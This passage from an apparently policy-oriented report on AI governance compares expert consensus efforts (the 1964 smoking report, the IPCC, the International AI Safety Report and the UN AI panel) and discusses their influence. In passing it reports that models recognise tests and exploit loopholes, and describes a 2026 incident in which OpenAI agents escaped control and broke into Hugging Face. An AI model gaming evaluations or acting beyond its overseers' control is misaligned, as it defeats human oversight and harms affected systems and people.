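CSIS also recommends that governments license private organisations to verify AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper, developed the idea. A Connecticut law allows up to five of these verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027, and the state's courts will give some weight to their findings. A bill in Ohio goes further. Under it, courts would presume that a verified company isn't liable for the harms its verifier checked for, unless there is clear evidence of serious misconduct. Critics have good reason to support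 independent checks but oppose that presumption, since it would weaken lawsuits before anyone knows whether the checks work.

Outside critics could also press for safer AI through state insurance regulators. California elects its insurance commissioner, and since 1988 its law has let members of the public challenge insurers' proposed rates and recover their costs if they contribute substantially. A critic could use such a challenge to argue that an insurer should charge less for well-tested AI, but the commissioner could not rule on whether a model is safe to release.

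Critics will probably influence developers most through the businesses that buy their models. If insurers charged hospitals and banks lower premiums for using models that independent evaluators had tested with deep access, a developer that refused such tests would start to lose customers.

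## Do expert consensus reports still carry weight?

Insurers, hospitals and governments that want to demand safer models have to know which safety claims to believe, and few can judge the research themselves. A consensus report is meant to solve this problem by having a recognised panel of experts read the evidence and publish what it shows, so that outsiders don't have to choose between rival scientists.

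### The 1964 report on smoking

In 1961 four American health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. Surgeon General Luther Terry, the government's chief public health doctor, set up a committee the next year. His office listed about 150 scientists and doctors, then let federal agencies, health groups and the Tobacco Institute (the industry's trade body) strike off any name without giving a reason. Terry also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. About half of the ten people he chose were smokers.

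The tobacco companies could hardly call this committee biased. Its members spent 14 months on more than 7,000 articles, including seven long-term studies that followed over 1.1 million men. Cigarette smokers in those studies died of lung cancer at nearly 11 times the rate of non-smokers. Because nobody could ethically run an experiment, the committee judged whether smoking was the cause by five criteria:

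- **Consistency.** Different researchers, using different methods, found the same link.
- **Strength.** The difference in risk was large, and it grew with the number of cigarettes.
- **Specificity.** Smoking raised the risk of lung cancer much more than that of most other diseases.
- **Timing.** People smoked before they fell ill.
- **Coherence.** The link fitted other facts, such as the rise in lung cancer after cigarettes became popular.

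The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. It was more careful about heart disease, which accounted for more of smokers' extra deaths than lung cancer did, and said the link might not be causal. Later Surgeons General concluded that smoking does cause heart disease.

Terry released the report on 11 January 1964. A week later the FTC proposed warnings on packets and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress passed a law that required a milder warning on packets and barred the FTC from requiring any in advertisements for several years. A ban on broadcast advertising took effect in 1971. Cigarette sales per adult fell by about 3.5 percent in 1964 but regained more than half of that by 1966. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent in 2023, and taxes, smoking bans and lawsuits all contributed. The report probably did more to make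 those measures possible than to persuade smokers directly.

### How the climate panel works

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Hundreds of scientists write its reports, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can reject wording that contradicts their chapters.

A government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it later. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by 2020, and it took the figure from IPCC work that the Dutch government had accepted. But governments can also remove findings that embarrass them. In 2014 they cut figures comparing emissions between groups of richer and poorer countries from one IPCC summary.

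Expert consensus reports are slow to produce. The IPCC's sixth round of reports took from 2015 to 2023. The delay matters less for the climate than it would for AI, because the basic physics of the climate doesn't change between reports.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a report on the risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK's AI Security Institute helps run it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed, the second on 25 November 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

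The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) was published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. China is on the list of nominating countries, but the United States is not. The advisers could comment on the text but, unlike governments in the IPCC, had no power to approve it. The report makes no policy recommendations.

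Their main findings include:

- AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.
- Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.
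- Existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, which the writers define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

The report's rules require it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, according to *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, a page on the British government's website. On jobs, for instance, the report includes both economists who expect new work to replace the old and those who expect lower employment and wages. According to the report, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Including all these views is honest, but a minister could use them to justify almost any policy.

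### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, where most leading developers are based, therefore opposed the panel from the start.

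The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July. The report covers more topics than the Safety Report, including jobs, languages, children and human rights, but the panel's mandate excludes military AI. The panel found that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. It also listed questions it could not yet answer with confidence, such as how much AI helps terrorists make biological weapons and whether existing rules on AI work.

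The preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that this hides the disagreements the panel is supposed to document. They want the panel to publish minority views and explain how it settles disputes. Dignum supported the idea of a panel and sat on the UN body that recommended creating it.

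On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face attack. Researchers had long warned that loss of control would require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as a sign of safety.

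The brief doesn't necessarily contradict the Safety Report's finding from February. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. That definition is easier to meet than one that requires having no clear way to regain control, and OpenAI did eventually stop its agents.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical problem. Their criticism is only partly fair, since the panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson in its press release. But the panel described training methods that give agents their own goals as the more serious concern, so a reader could easily conclude that the remedy is more research rather than liability for OpenAI.

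### Two panels, one chair

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims, including the one about developers' control over safety data. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

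Terry's committee had no member with a known position on smoking, whereas Bengio has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI for years. Critics of both reports can easily point to those warnings. But excluding everyone with a public view would be harder today, because so many leading AI researchers have signed a letter or statement about the risks.

The panel's funding gives critics another reason to doubt its reports. Its named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues complained in July that the panel had not disclosed the amounts, the conditions or its members' own interests. Ahmed (2026) later reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the developers it assessed. None of this shows that money changed a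 finding. Publishing each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, would at least let readers judge for themselves.

### How much do AI researchers agree?

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5 percent. The average was much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

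Many of these estimates are also unstable. Respondents to the same survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though the two questions were nearly the same. Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and their views may have changed a lot since 2023.

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about why agents would seek resources. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

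A 2013 review of published climate papers found that 97 percent of those taking a position on the cause of global warming attributed it to humans. No AI panel could honestly report that much agreement about extinction. But Terry's committee on smoking didn't need to be equally certain about everything, and was firm about lung cancer but cautious about heart disease. An AI panel could also state firmly that agents have broken into real systems and that models often recognise when they are being tested, while reporting that the odds of catastrophe are disputed.

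### Four tests

| | 1964 smoking report | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree enough? | Yes, on lung cancer in men | Yes, on the cause of warming | On test results and incidents; not on catastrophe | On test results and incidents; not on catastrophe |
| Does it get unpublished company evidence? | No | Seldom needs it | No right to it; companies comment on drafts | No right to it |
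| Do findings stay current? | Yes | Mostly | For months; updates help | For months; briefs help |
| Must a government respond? | No, but the FTC acted within a week | No, but governments approve the summaries | No | No, but a yearly UN meeting discusses the findings |

Terry's committee also lacked the companies' private research. The 1963 Brown & Williamson memo that called nicotine addictive was part of an internal debate over what to give the committee, and the company withheld its nicotine studies. The committee then described smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, and no Surgeon General's report fully corrected this until 1988. The committee still got lung cancer right because that evidence came from death certificates, not from the companies.

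AI panels depend more on what companies disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the Safety Report, but it relies on published evidence. The UN panel acknowledges that even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Neither panel can order a company to hand anything over. METR, which had private access to four developers for its first Frontier Risk Report, could answer questions that neither panel could.

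The Safety Report (Bengio et al.) also goes out of date quickly. Its February edition used evidence published before December 2025 and cited half-hour tasks. By November, METR's time horizon for the best public models had reached 27 hours. METR's measure doesn't require reliable success, but the gap is far too large for that alone to explain.

Shorter publications help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the panel's working groups publish updates every six months, with special reports on urgent topics. The thematic brief came out about two months after Hugging Face announced the break-in, which is very fast for a UN body. The panel's next annual report should inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

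### Citation and influence

Officials have noticed both reports. Singapore's digital minister and the director of the UK's AI Security Institute discussed the Safety Report at a February summit in India, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). At the launch of the UN panel's report, António Guterres told governments "do not wait" and said that nobody could still claim ignorance (UN News, 2026). But Guterres had called for rules on AI long before the panel existed, so although the speech shows that he found the report useful, it doesn't show that the report changed his mind.

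A report has influence if a decision would have been different without it. The Dutch emissions ruling nearly meets this test, because the judges took their number from the IPCC's work. No law or court ruling seems to depend on either AI report in that way. Neither report contains a comparable number, such as a maximum acceptable rate of unauthorised actions by agents.

A different expert report has a better claim to having influenced SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier AI. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 contains all three, and Newsom's office credited the group when he signed it. Two of the group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also wrote for the Safety Report, so some of the same expertise reached the law through this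 group. The official who had to sign the bill had asked for the group's advice, an advantage neither international panel had.

Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, so it is hard to separate the Safety Report's effect on European rules from his own.

The UN brief could still matter in court. A developer whose agents escape in 2027 will struggle to argue that the escape was unforeseeable, because a panel appointed by the General Assembly described the danger in September 2026. A judge might not accept the brief as proof of what happened at OpenAI, but an expert witness could rely on it.

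### Common ground or delay?

Supporters of consensus reports can point to the cumulative effect of the IPCC's work. Its first report, in 1990, helped governments negotiate the 1992 climate treaty. In 1995 the IPCC found a "discernible" human influence on the climate, and by 2021 it called that influence unequivocal. Each report made it harder to reopen the basic science at the next negotiation.

The AI reports could do this too. Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, advised on the same Safety Report as Arvind Narayanan, who thinks of AI as a normal technology. China and Russia both voted for the UN panel. Most governments cannot test a frontier model themselves, and the panel also gives them evidence. According to *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件* (Shang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the brief, the panel found that no single institution or country sees enough incidents to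 recognise every new pattern of risk. An international body that collected incident reports could help identify these patterns.

Critics can cite the IPCC as a warning, because global emissions kept rising for decades after its first report. Panels also tend to leave out what they can't agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but this range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the published research gave no agreed way to estimate it. Readers who saw only the range could easily have underestimated the danger. An AI panel could make the same mistake by saying little about the most severe risks because experts disagree about them most.

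A government that doesn't want to act can also say it will wait for the next edition, just as tobacco companies asked for more research. Both AI panels warn against this and call the choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma", but neither says how much evidence is enough.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed splitting the work between a broad UN process, which would build legitimacy over several years, and a faster, scientist-led report on advanced AI every year. Governments now have roughly this arrangement, although the UN panel has also been quick. Most of the delay now comes from governments. A legislature could shorten it by requiring a regulator to respond publicly to each new report within, say, 90 days, and to give reasons if it decides to do nothing.

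Outside watchdogs can use the panels before such a law passes. The UN panel plans to consult researchers before its 2027 report, so critics can submit incident records and test results that developers left out of their system cards. They can also ask the panel to list the information it requested from each developer but did not get.
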